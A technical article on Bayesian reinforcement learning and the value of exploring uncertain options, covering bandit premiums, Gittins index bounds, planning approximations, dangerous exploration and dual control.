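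When choosing actions inside the simulations, the learner adds a UCB-style bonus to the averages of rarely tried actions. This bonus only directs computing time to branches that might turn out to be good. The learner makes its real choice using the averages without the bonus, so any preference for an uncertain action comes from the rewards in the simulated futures.

They compared the algorithm with Gittins indices on bandit problems, where the exact answer is available. One case has a discount factor of 0.95, a safe option with a reward of 0.5, and an uncertain option with counts of 17 successes and 19 failures. The uncertain option's posterior mean is 0.472, but its Gittins index is 0.5044, so the exact learner chooses it. The algorithm is slow to find the right answer in cases like this because the two choices have such similar discounted total rewards (10.088 and 10.084).

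The advantage of planning ahead was larger in problems that resemble the corridor. In one, the learner moves around a 10 × 10 grid with a single rewarding cell, in the corner opposite its start. Over 2,000 steps, BAMCP earned 32.7 on average, against 21.8 for the best of the three other methods tested. In a 264-state maze with three flags to collect, it earned 965, against a previously published result of 818 for the best other method. These are small simulated problems, and BAMCP's designers ran the tests, though they used the best parameter setting for each of the other methods they ran.

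Their 2014 paper applies the same planner to a problem where trying things can lose a lot of reward. The learner sees the attributes of mushrooms from a real dataset, one at a time, and can eat or ignore each one. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, and eating a poisonous one gives −15. Since 51.8 per cent are edible, eating at random loses about 4.6 per mushroom on average, while ignoring them all gives 0. The planner started with no labelled examples and a statistical model that didn't describe how the data had arisen, but its discounted total reward after 150 steps was still positive. Thompson sampling did worse with the same model.

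The planner doesn't always explore, however. In a second experiment, Guez and colleagues gave it a series of small tasks, each with three options whose rewards could be 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10 with equal probability. An untried option was therefore worth −0.8 on average, and skipping a task was worth 0. When the tasks came in only a few kinds, results from one task helped with later ones, and the planner tried options and earned a positive total. As the number of kinds grew, it skipped more tasks and its total fell towards zero. If every task is of a new kind, nothing the learner finds out is useful later, and the exact solution is to skip them all. Thompson sampling kept trying options anyway, because when the prior supplies nearly all the information, a random draw makes at least one of three options look profitable 78 per cent of the time.

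### Replacing the future belief with a bonus

Kolter and Ng's approximation is much simpler. They leave the belief fixed during planning and add an exploration bonus to make up for what this omits:

Ṽ_H(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + β/(1 + n(s, a)) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | b, s, a) · Ṽ_(H−1)(s′, b) }.

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, including the counts in its prior, and β sets the size of the bonus. The last term uses b instead of b′, so the planner only has to consider the ordinary states, and standard methods can solve the equation quickly. After each real step, the learner updates its belief and solves the equation again.

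The guarantee applies when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 2H². It also requires the learner to stop updating its belief about an action in a state once the count there exceeds 4H³/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's value is then within ε of the Bayes-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. That number is at most of the order of

(|S||A|H⁶/ε²) · log(|S||A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of actions. These steps may come at any time, so the guarantee doesn't mean that the learner makes all its mistakes early.

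The proof depends on how much one observation can change the learner's predictions. If the learner has n counts for an action, one more observation changes the probabilities of the next states by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. This can affect the value of the remaining steps by at most H times the change, and it can matter on at most H later visits. Multiplying these bounds gives 2H²/(1 + n), which is roughly why a bonus of this size always covers the value of learning.

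The bonus that the guarantee requires is usually far larger than necessary. Kolter and Ng tested the method on a chain of five states with a horizon of six, where the guarantee requires β = 72 but the best value in practice was 2.5. Guez and colleagues found that each of their test problems needed a different β, and that the bonus earned only 10 on the 10 × 10 grid, where BAMCP earned 32.7. A rule that depends only on visit counts can't account for how far away the information is or what the learner could do with it.

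Kolter and Ng's bonus also shrinks faster than bonuses based on confidence bounds, which typically have the form β/√n. With β = 1, Kolter and Ng's bonus is about 0.01 after 100 visits and 0.0001 after 10,000, while a confidence-bound bonus is 0.1 and then 0.01. A confidence-bound bonus reflects how wrong the learner might still be, since the typical error in an estimated mean falls as 1/√n. Kolter and Ng's bonus reflects how far one more observation can move the estimate, which falls as 1/n. Another success raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.667 for an option with one success and one failure, but only to 0.505 for an option with 50 of each.

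Kolter and Ng prove that this faster decay unavoidably creates a risk of settling on the worse option. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 3/4, which the learner doesn't know, and another pays a known reward slightly below 3/4. For any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is a known reward for which the learner abandons the better option for good with probability at least 0.15. This happens when an unlucky run lowers the learner's estimate of the better option and the bonus is too small to compensate. The learner then switches to the known option, which provides no new information that could bring it back. Kolter and Ng point out that exact Bayesian learners can also settle permanently on the wrong option.

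Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. Many exploration algorithms aim to become nearly optimal in the true environment, whatever it is, and for that they need a bonus that shrinks slowly. A Bayes-optimal learner has a different aim, so it stops testing an option when it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain, even if it might still be wrong about that option. In the five-state chain, Kolter and Ng's method earned more reward than a method with a β/√n bonus when each used its best β, though they caution that the chain is too small for a rigorous comparison.

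### How many steps ahead the premium can matter

The premium disappears once the learner has nothing left to find out. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, measure how long this can take when the true environment is one of a finite list of candidates. The information horizon of a plan is the first step at which the learner is guaranteed to know which candidate is true, whatever happens along the way. From then on b′ always equals b, and the Bayes-optimal plan is the ordinary best plan for that environment.

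In the corridor, a learner that walks straight to the far end knows by its fourth choice whether the reward is there, so this plan's information horizon is 4. With 20 steps left, the value of learning affects only the first three choices, and the learner can treat the other 17 as a problem with known rewards.

The information horizon of a problem is the longest horizon of any possible plan, including bad plans. For the corridor it is infinite, because a learner that never leaves home never resolves its uncertainty. The measure therefore describes worst-case difficulty, and it can greatly overstate how long the premium matters to a learner that plans well. The premium may also vanish before the learner is certain, if the same actions are best under all the remaining candidates.

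Exact planning takes less computation when the information horizon is short. The planner first solves each candidate environment as if it were known to be the true one. It then plans over beliefs only up to the information horizon and uses these solutions for the steps after it. This requires knowing the information horizon in advance, which Arumugam and Singh acknowledge is rarely possible.

In many problems the learner never becomes completely certain. For example, no finite number of flips reveals a coin's exact bias. Arumugam and Singh, still assuming a finite list of candidates, group similar beliefs together and treat a nearly certain belief as certain, which can make an infinite information horizon finite. If grouping moves no belief by more than δ, the resulting plan loses at most 4δ(H − 1)H² in expected total reward from the first step, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps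 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 30,400δ, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 20 would require grouping to move no belief by more than about 1/30,000. They suggest that this analysis may also help explain agents trained by meta-learning, which already work with approximate beliefs.

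## The case that uncertainty should leave value unchanged or lower it

In the problems so far, the learner saw every reward it earned, could use what it saw in later choices, and could always go back to what it had been doing. People who think uncertainty adds nothing to an option's value, or lowers it, often have in mind a decision where one of these conditions fails. Others accept the conditions but don't want to maximize expected reward.

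### When nobody can use the result

The premium is zero on the last choice. It is also zero, however many choices remain, if no result arrives in time to affect a later choice. A doctor who has to treat 200 patients before any results come in should use the treatment with the higher expected reward.

Delay has a milder effect. In the three-choice problem, suppose each result arrives one step late, so that the learner sees the first result only before its third choice. If it tries the uncertain option first, it does best to take the safe reward on the second step and then choose with the result in hand. This is worth

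1/2 + s + (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × s) = 5/6 + 3s/2,

which equals the safe total of 3s at s = 5/9. The delay therefore lowers the break-even value from 0.591 to 0.556. With a delay of two steps, the first result arrives after the last choice and the premium is zero.

None of this conflicts with the Bayesian calculation, which gives the same answers. The mistake would be to take a premium from a long bandit problem and apply it to a decision that only resembles one. (Proposals for myopic training of AI systems try to create this condition on purpose.)

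### When the information comes anyway

An investor can watch a share's price without owning the share. Similarly, suppose the learner in the two-choice problem sees how the uncertain option would have turned out even when it takes the safe one. With a safe reward of 0.52, taking the safe option first is worth 0.52 + 0.593 = 1.113, while trying the uncertain option first is still worth 1.093. The learner gets the same information either way, so it should first take the option with the higher expected reward.

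If the learner sees the result of the option it didn't choose only with probability q, the premium is (1 − q)/(18 − 6q). This is 0.056 when q is zero, 0.033 when q is 1/2, and zero when q is 1.

The premium can even be negative if the safe option is the better source of information. Suppose the safe option is a day of laboratory work that earns s and measures the uncertain option's success probability exactly, while trying the option gives only one success or failure. Under a uniform prior, the better of the measured probability and s is worth (1 + s²)/2 on average. The two plans are equal when

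s + (1 + s²)/2 = 5/6 + s/2,

or s = 0.457. The learner would rather spend the first day in the laboratory for 0.46 than try an option with an expected reward of 0.5. The premium couldn't be negative in the earlier bandit problems because a safe step taught the learner nothing.

Outside information can also arrive steadily whatever the learner does. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) studies such a source and uses it to work out when to bring in an external expert.

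But somebody still has to produce the information. If two doctors each wait for the other to try a new treatment, neither learns anything about it. A doctor also can't see how a patient would have responded to a treatment the patient didn't get, so in medicine q is often close to zero.

### When the learner sees only a proxy

A hospital may judge treatments by a blood test when its goal is long-term health. Suppose an option's true value per step is v + h. One trial reveals v, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The learner never observes h, which is independent of v and equally likely to be 3 or −3. The option's expected value is therefore zero.

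With two choices, trying the option first is worth 0 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × s, which equals 2s at the break-even value, s = 1/3. If a trial revealed both parts, the learner would find a true value of 4, 2, −2 or −4, and the break-even value would rise to 1. Uncertainty that no observation can reduce adds nothing to the premium. If the learner already knew the visible part and was uncertain only about the hidden one, the premium would be zero, even though its belief about the true value would still have a standard deviation of 3.

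The learner therefore gives up as much as 1/3 of expected true value to study the proxy. This is worthwhile as long as the two parts are independent, because each additional unit of the visible part then adds one unit of expected true value.

Exploring can be a bad choice if high readings predict a poor hidden part. For example, a drug might improve a blood test through the same mechanism that damages the kidneys. Suppose the hidden part averages −c × v after a reading of v, so the expected true value is (1 − c) × v. The table compares a learner that knows c with one that wrongly assumes the measured and hidden parts are independent. The safe reward is 0.3, so two safe steps earn 0.6.

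| c | Expected true value after a reading of 1 | Break-even safe reward if the learner knows c | Two-step total if it assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.35 |

When c is 2, a learner that knows this still finds the reading useful and leaves the option after a high one. The mistaken learner stays after a high reading and never discovers its error, because it never sees the hidden part. A longer horizon increases its loss because the learner stays for all the remaining steps.

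The premium can also steer the learner towards such errors. If the visible part is equally likely to be a or −a, the break-even value is a/3. A familiar kind of option might have a = 0.2, for a premium of 0.07, and an unfamiliar kind a = 1, for a premium of 0.33. The learner has little data about the unfamiliar kind, so the prior is wide and nobody has checked that the proxy works there. The premium is therefore largest where the proxy is least reliable. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this error can occur without noise in the readings.

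A defender of the premium would reply that the learner should include doubts about the proxy in its prior. If it assigns probability p to the reversed case (c = 2) and otherwise trusts the proxy, a reading of v implies an expected true value of (1 − 2p) × v. The premium is then (1 − 2p) × a/3 for any p up to 1/2, so p = 1/4 halves it and p = 1/2 removes it. However, the learner cannot use proxy data, no matter how much it has, to check whether p is about right, so the people who set the prior have to get p from another source.

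### When a mistake is irreversible

Suppose an untried action gives 0.6 each time the learner uses it, but each use has a 10 per cent chance of ending all later reward. The safe action gives 0.5. With one step left, the learner should take the dangerous action. With ten steps left, taking it every time is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) = 3.91, while ten safe steps are worth 5. Taking it once and then the safe action nine times is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.65. The best plan is to take the safe action for eight steps and the dangerous action for the last two, for a total of 5.14.

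A longer horizon makes this learner more careful because it has more reward left to lose. The earlier argument for the premium depended on the learner being able to leave after a bad result, but here a bad result prevents it from leaving.

The outcome changes if surviving teaches the learner something. Suppose the action has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal on first use, and if it isn't, it is harmless forever. A learner that survives can then get 0.6 on every remaining step. With ten steps, trying it is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 9 = 5.46, which is more than the 5 from refusing. If the chance of a fatal action is 20 per cent, trying it is worth only 4.92, and the learner should refuse. At 20 per cent, trying is still better with five steps or fewer, and worse with seven or more.

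Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result about dangerous exploration. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that it could still achieve from its current position. They show that any agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They count losing that ability as incapacitation, since an advanced agent that can't harm itself in any way can't do much else either.

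The proof works as follows. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a limited number of times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that never makes this try fails in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With ε at one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1 per cent. (The proof assumes that the true environment has no route to near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.)

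A Bayes-optimal learner has no such guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues point out that this may protect it. In one of their examples, the first action always gives 1/2. The second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 1/2 that this time never comes. The discount factor is 0.9, and at the start there is a 1/4 chance that the second action already works. On a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying it once is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never work rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the learner stops exploring.

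This protection depends on a prior that assigns enough probability to the danger. In the first example, a learner that assigned each use a 1 per cent chance of ending all reward, instead of 10 per cent, would take the dangerous action on all ten steps and earn 3.91 on average instead of 5.14.

### Acting on the worst plausible case

Designers who don't trust the prior could make the agent treat uncertainty as a reason to avoid an action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that takes its models of the world in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

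In the corridor, the far end has a reward with probability 1/4, so the most probable model is that it has none. The pessimistic agent's set of models always includes this one, under which walking to the end and back only loses reward. The agent therefore stays at home however many steps remain.

Since such an agent would rarely try anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent would in its worst case, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the chance that it defers falls to zero.

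Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E, the argument uses an imagined copy of the true environment that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The agent can't rule out this copy by observation before E happens. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. If the copy has prior probability w, the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w. When w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to bring this bound down to 1 per cent.

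The result is relevant to proxy rewards because the designers don't have to describe E in advance. An agent that avoids unprecedented events also avoids unfamiliar situations where the proxy reward might be high but the outcome bad. However, the argument applies equally to good events, so a very pessimistic agent passes up discoveries unless the mentor makes them. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that the ideal agent can't be computed in practice.

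### Caution and probing

Control engineers have studied a similar conflict since the work of the Soviet theorist A. A. Feldbaum. He observed that a control action can have a "dual effect", moving a system and also affecting how much the controller learns about it. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, concluded from two simple problems that the best control may have to allow for both caution and probing. Caution means acting less strongly because the system's response is uncertain, and probing means acting partly to learn what that response is.

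Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 3.5 units above its target. A dose u lowers it by 0.5u on average, but the effect per unit of dose has a variance of 0.5 across patients. The doctor wants to keep both the remaining gap and the dose small, and minimizes the sum of their squares. If every patient responded in the average way, the best dose would be

0.5 × 3.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 1.4.

With the uncertainty, the expected squared gap grows by 0.5u², and the best dose falls to

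0.5 × 3.5 / (1 + 0.5² + 0.5) = 1.0.

Here uncertainty counts against strong action even when there is only one choice to make. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so an unexpectedly strong or weak response does more harm than an average response would suggest. The expected reward of each dose already includes this reason for caution. The uncertainty premium is added to that expected reward and corresponds to probing.

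Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated two-period versions of such problems. For each, they compared a controller that treats its estimate of the response as exact, their own method, which has explicit terms for caution and probing, and the best first action they could find using 10,000 simulated runs per candidate. The numbers in brackets are average costs.

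| Case | Estimate treated as exact | Bar-Shalom and Tse's method | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response −0.5 | 2.53 (18.16) | 1.33 (17.35) | 1.63 (17.23) |
| Average response 0 | 0 (24.10) | 2.40 (18.70) | 1.67 (17.60) |
| Average response −0.5, no cost on the first-period gap | 0.34 (0.656) | 0.08 (0.681) | 0.85 (0.605) |

In the first case, caution outweighs probing, so the best action is much weaker than it would be if the controller ignored uncertainty. In the second, the controller assigns equal probability to its action pushing the system in either direction, so the estimated average effect is zero. If it treats that average as exact, it doesn't act and learns nothing about how the system responds. Acting anyway reduces the loss by about a quarter.

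Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that caution dominated in six of their seven cases, all but the one with an average response of zero. Their simulations don't fully support this. In the third case above, the best first action is more than twice as strong as the one chosen by ignoring uncertainty. Missing the target in the first period carries no direct penalty in that case, so the controller can use the period to learn.

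Probing has no value if the controller learns equally well whatever it does, a condition control theorists call the absence of a dual effect. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (1974), Bar-Shalom and Tse distinguished controllers that plan for what they will learn from those that only update after each measurement. They also connected the absence of a dual effect with the rule of treating estimates as exact. Derpich and Yüksel later gave a counterexample to this part of the theory in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (2022).

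### Aversion to ambiguity

A risk-averse learner dislikes variable outcomes even when it knows their probabilities, while an ambiguity-averse learner dislikes not knowing the probabilities. A common model of ambiguity aversion replaces the learner's single prior with a set of priors and judges each plan by the prior under which that plan does worst.

To see what this does to the premium, suppose the learner lowers every estimated success probability by 0.1. The uncertain option then counts as 0.4 instead of 0.5 before any trial, and as 0.567 instead of 0.667 after one success. With two choices, trying it first is worth

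0.4 + 0.4 × 0.567 + 0.6 × s,

which equals 2s at s = 0.448. The premium over the posterior mean of 0.5 is therefore −0.052. The same calculation for longer horizons gives:

| Choices left | Break-even safe reward | Premium over the mean of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.448 | −0.052 |
| 3 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 4 | 0.495 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.010 |

This learner still values information, since its break-even value is above 0.4 whenever it has more than one choice. With five choices, the value of information outweighs the learner's aversion to ambiguity.

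Samuel Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty*, study this conflict in full bandit problems. Their learner builds a range of plausible success probabilities from its data and assumes the worst value in the range at every step. The range narrows as the data accumulate, and one setting controls its width. The discount factor controls how much later rewards count.

With a narrow range and a discount factor of 0.9999, the learner valued uncertain options above their estimated reward, but with a very wide range it valued them below that estimate. Between these extremes, it was optimistic about options that already looked good and pessimistic about those that looked bad. Cohen and Treetanthiploet compare this with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. Here a similar distortion arises from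 learning combined with caution, without assuming that the learner misjudges probabilities.

They also prove a weaker version of the Gittins theorem for ambiguity-averse learners. With a set of priors, the worst-case prior can change as results come in, so a plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow. Choosing the option with the best index is optimal only in a weaker sense, roughly that the learner would have no reason to deviate if it also received a suitable series of side payments, each known one step in advance.

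Moderate caution may help in practice. Cohen and Treetanthiploet ran 1,000 simulations with 50 options and 10,000 plays each, and measured how much reward the learner lost compared with always choosing the best option. Moderate caution reduced both the typical loss and its variation between runs, while extreme caution made the learner settle too early on poor options. These results come from one family of simulated problems, and the best amount of caution may differ elsewhere.

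In other models, too, ambiguity aversion discourages exploration. Anderson (2012) shows that ambiguity-averse agents have lower Gittins indices than is optimal and so appear to undervalue information. Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, finds that ambiguity about an option makes a learner less willing to try it but more willing to try the others. *Robust Experimentation* calculates how much an employer who delegates the testing of a new project would have to pay an ambiguity-averse agent to experiment as an ambiguity-neutral one would.

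A learner that maximizes expected reward under its prior has no reason to be this cautious. In the two-choice problem with a safe reward of 0.52, the cautious learner in the table takes the safe option twice, which lowers its expected reward by 0.053. It may still earn more than a learner that tries the uncertain option first if the prior is too optimistic.

### When a premium does arise

For a learner that maximizes expected reward, most of these cases reduce to one comparison. Let μ be the uncertain option's posterior mean and s the safe reward. The learner should try the option now if

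s − μ < G_try − G_safe − L.

G_try is the gain in later expected reward from what the learner would learn from a trial. G_safe is the gain from what it would learn on a safe step instead. L is the later reward it expects to lose because a trial may leave it in a worse position. All three refer to true reward, whether or not the learner can observe it.

The premium is positive if the right-hand side is above zero when s equals μ. Some result of the trial must be able to improve a later choice, and a safe step must provide less useful information than the trial. The expected damage from the trial must also be smaller than the value of the extra information. In a standard bandit problem, G_safe and L are both zero, so it is enough that some result could improve a later choice. For an ambiguity-averse learner, the value of the information must also exceed the amount by which the learner marks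 the option down.

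## What sets the size of the premium

In a standard bandit problem, the size of the premium depends on how unsure the learner is about the option's mean, how noisy single rewards are, and how much weight the learner gives later rewards (the horizon). These factors are hard to study separately when options pay 1 or 0, because the noise changes whenever the mean does. With normally distributed rewards, the noise can stay fixed as the mean changes. Suppose the learner's belief about the mean is normal, with mean μ and variance v (a prior width of √v), and single rewards vary around the true mean with known variance σ². Raising μ raises the break-even value by the same amount, so the premium depends only on v, σ² and the horizon.

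### A formula for two choices

A trial will move the posterior mean up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has standard deviation

d = v / √(v + σ²).

Without noise, a single reward reveals the mean, so d equals the prior width. When the noise is large, the learner gives each reward little weight, so d is small.

Suppose two choices remain and the safe reward is μ + p. Trying the uncertain option gives up p in expected reward on the first step. On the second step, the learner gains the amount by which the new posterior mean exceeds the safe reward, or nothing if it falls short. The break-even value of p satisfies p = E[max(M − p, 0)], where M is the change in the posterior mean, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation d. The solution is p = 0.276 × d. This matches the figures of 0.195 and 0.113 in Lattimore's two-step example.

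| Prior width | Noise (standard deviation) | Premium | Premium divided by prior width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.494 | 0.247 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.276 | 0.276 |

Doubling the prior width from 0.5 to 1 more than triples the premium. With a wider prior, the true mean can lie further above the safe reward, and the learner responds more strongly to each reward. Doubling the noise from 1 to 2 lowers the premium by more than a third.

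### Noise and prior width over longer horizons

The same pattern holds for longer horizons, and *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) proves it with two short arguments. The first concerns noise. Suppose two learners have the same belief about an option, but one sees rewards with a noise variance of 1 and the other with a noise variance of 4. The learner with cleaner rewards could add a random number with variance 3 to each reward before looking at it, and then follow the other learner's plan. The added numbers don't change its expected reward, because they average zero and the learner decides whether to play before drawing each one. It can therefore do at least as well as the learner with noisier rewards, and may do better by leaving the rewards alone, so more noise can never raise the premium.

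Doubling the prior width at least doubles the premium. If the prior width and the noise both double, the premium exactly doubles, because the change is equivalent to measuring rewards in units half as large. Cutting the noise back to its old level then leaves only the prior width doubled, and this cut can't lower the premium. In Yao's terms, the premium divided by the prior standard deviation never falls as the prior variance grows.

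### Other kinds of reward

Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, studied the uncertainty premium, which is the difference between the Gittins index and the expected immediate reward. They showed that when two options have the same expected reward, the more uncertain one has the larger premium, both for normally distributed rewards and for rewards of 1 or 0. The earlier table of options with equal counts of success and failure is an example.

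*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* extends this to a large family of reward distributions, including counts of random events and waiting times. It measures the learner's information by the prior weight, the number of observations the prior is worth. For a given prior mean, the break-even value falls as the prior weight rises, both for fixed horizons and for steady discounting. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) proves a similar result for a learner that doesn't even know the shape of the reward distribution. Murray Clayton and Donald Berry had conjectured that result in 1985 for equally weighted steps.

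These results compare priors of similar shape. Variance alone doesn't determine the premium, because the learner can leave a bad option but can keep a good one. Suppose one trial reveals an option's reward exactly, the discount factor is 0.9, and each of these options has an expected reward of 0.5:

| Possible rewards | Standard deviation of belief | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0.444 | 0.167 | 0.237 |
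| 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0.556 | 0.167 | 0.049 |
| 0.75 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0.472 | 0.083 | 0.118 |

The option that might be excellent has a premium almost five times that of the option that might be terrible, though the learner's beliefs about both have the same standard deviation. Even the third option, with half that standard deviation, has a larger premium than the one that might be terrible.

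It is also hard to say which of two uncertain options a learner should try first. In 1972 Berry considered two options that pay 1 or 0, with equal prior means and a fixed number of equally weighted choices. He conjectured that the learner should start with the option it knows less about. With steady discounting, this follows from the Gittins index theorem because the less familiar option has the higher index. It is also easy to check when there are only two choices, since the more uncertain option offers the larger expected gain on the second. With more choices, the learner might do better by starting with the familiar option and trying the other later, and there is no index to decide between them. *Structural Properties* proves that the learner's expected total rises when either option becomes more uncertain, but this doesn't show which option to try first. Berry's conjecture was still open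 when the paper appeared in 2011. Yao had suggested that the same should hold for normal rewards.

### A ceiling and a floor for any horizon

For longer horizons the normal premium has no simple exact formula, but two hypothetical cases bound it. Let H be the horizon, or the effective horizon if the learner discounts.

Suppose that one trial revealed the option's true mean. The learner would give up p on the first step and then, if the mean turned out to be above the safe reward, gain the difference on all the remaining H − 1 steps. The premium would be k × √v, where k solves

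k = (H − 1) × E[max(Z − k, 0)]

and Z is a standard normal variable. A real learner sees only noisy rewards, so its premium can't be higher than this.

Now suppose instead that the learner makes one ordinary trial and then has to commit to whichever option looks better. The equation is the same except that the learner's estimate moves by d instead of √v. Any real learner could follow this plan, so its premium can't be lower than k × d. Putting the two together gives

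k × v/√(v + σ²) ≤ premium ≤ k × √v.

With two choices, k is 0.276 and the premium equals the lower limit. With ten choices, k is 0.90, so if the noise variance equals the prior variance, the premium is between 0.64 and 0.90 prior standard deviations.

### Very patient learners

Russo (2019) proves in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the Gittins index approaches a quantile of the learner's belief about the option's mean, and the level of that quantile is the discount factor itself. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the learner thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the true mean is below this quantile. For a normal belief, it lies 2.33 standard deviations above the posterior mean.

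Half of his proof uses the imaginary trial that reveals everything. For the other half, he needs a better plan than a single trial, because one noisy reward may leave a lot of uncertainty however long the horizon is. His learner makes L trials and then commits, with L close to

(σ²/v) × (log(1/(1 − β)))²,

where β is the discount factor. If the prior and noise variances are equal and β is 0.9999, this comes to 85 trials. By then the learner has removed almost 99 per cent of the variance in its belief about the mean, and has used less than 1 per cent of its effective horizon of 10,000 steps. The cost of the trials therefore becomes negligible as patience grows, and the two halves of the proof meet at the same value.

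The table gives these limiting values in prior standard deviations, along with the limits on the exact premium. The lower limits assume that the noise variance equals the prior variance.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Exact premium is at least | Exact premium is at most | Russo's limiting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 2.33 |
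| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 3.09 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 2.17 | 3.06 | 3.72 |

Russo's theorem is about the limit, and its quantiles are poor estimates at every discount factor in the table. At 0.5 the quantile is the posterior mean, which would mean no premium. In the other rows it is too high even for a learner that sees no noise. The error eventually vanishes, but very slowly. With an effective horizon of a million steps, the quantile is still 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the ceiling is 4.12.

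The premium also grows slowly with patience. Extending the effective horizon from 100 to 10,000 steps less than doubles the premium's ceiling, from 1.72 to 3.06 standard deviations. Under a normal belief, means far above the average are extremely unlikely, so searching for one is worthwhile only with a much longer horizon.

Lattimore proves a similar result for a fixed number of choices. With a noise variance of 1, he writes the premium as √(2v × log B) and shows that B is at most H/(log H)^(3/2). It is also at least some constant times the smaller of

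H/(log H)^(3/2) and Hv/(log(Hv))^(1/2).

Any logarithm below 1 counts as 1 here. The second quantity matters when the prior is narrow compared with the noise, so that it takes many rewards to change the learner's estimate much. The theorem doesn't give the constant, but Lattimore found that 1/4 fits his computed values well. For H = 1,000 and v = 1, that constant gives a premium of 2.29, within the limits of 1.72 and 2.44 in the table. If the prior variance is only 0.01, the premium is 0.10. The formula isn't suitable for very short horizons. With v = 1, it gives a premium of zero for any horizon up to 21 steps, but the exact premium with only two choices to make is 0.195.

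### Narrow priors and the diffusion approximation

When the learner already knows a lot about an option, the ceiling of k × √v is far too high. The diffusion approximation gives a better bound by replacing separate rewards with a continuous noisy stream. The learner can then quit at any instant instead of waiting for the next reward, which makes the ability to stop more valuable. Yao proves that the diffusion premium is always above the exact premium.

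John Bather had already found a simple bound on the diffusion premium in 1983. With a noise variance of 1 and c equal to minus the logarithm of the discount factor, it implies that

premium ≤ v / √(2c).

For a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior variance of 0.01, the exact premium is 0.016, Bather's bound is 0.022, and the noise-free ceiling is 0.090. For a prior variance of 1, Bather's bound is 2.18 and the ceiling is 0.90. At this discount factor, Bather's bound is tighter than the ceiling for prior variances below about 0.17 and looser above that.

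Bather's bound is proportional to the prior variance. When the prior is very narrow, the exact premium is also nearly proportional to the variance, so halving the prior width divides the premium by about four. Yao improves the estimate by subtracting 0.583 × v/√(1 + v), a correction based on Herman Chernoff's work on the difference between continuous and step-by-step stopping. In the example with variance 0.01, the corrected estimate is 0.0160 and the exact premium is 0.0156. The estimate is much less accurate when the prior is wide and the learner is patient. For a variance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 0.65, while the exact premium is 0.353.

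Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai proposed a formula in 2002 that was meant to cover the whole range. Yao reproduces it as an approximation to the diffusion premium divided by the prior standard deviation. It depends only on v/c and has five pieces. When v/c is between 5 and 15, it is

0.77 − 0.58/√(v/c).

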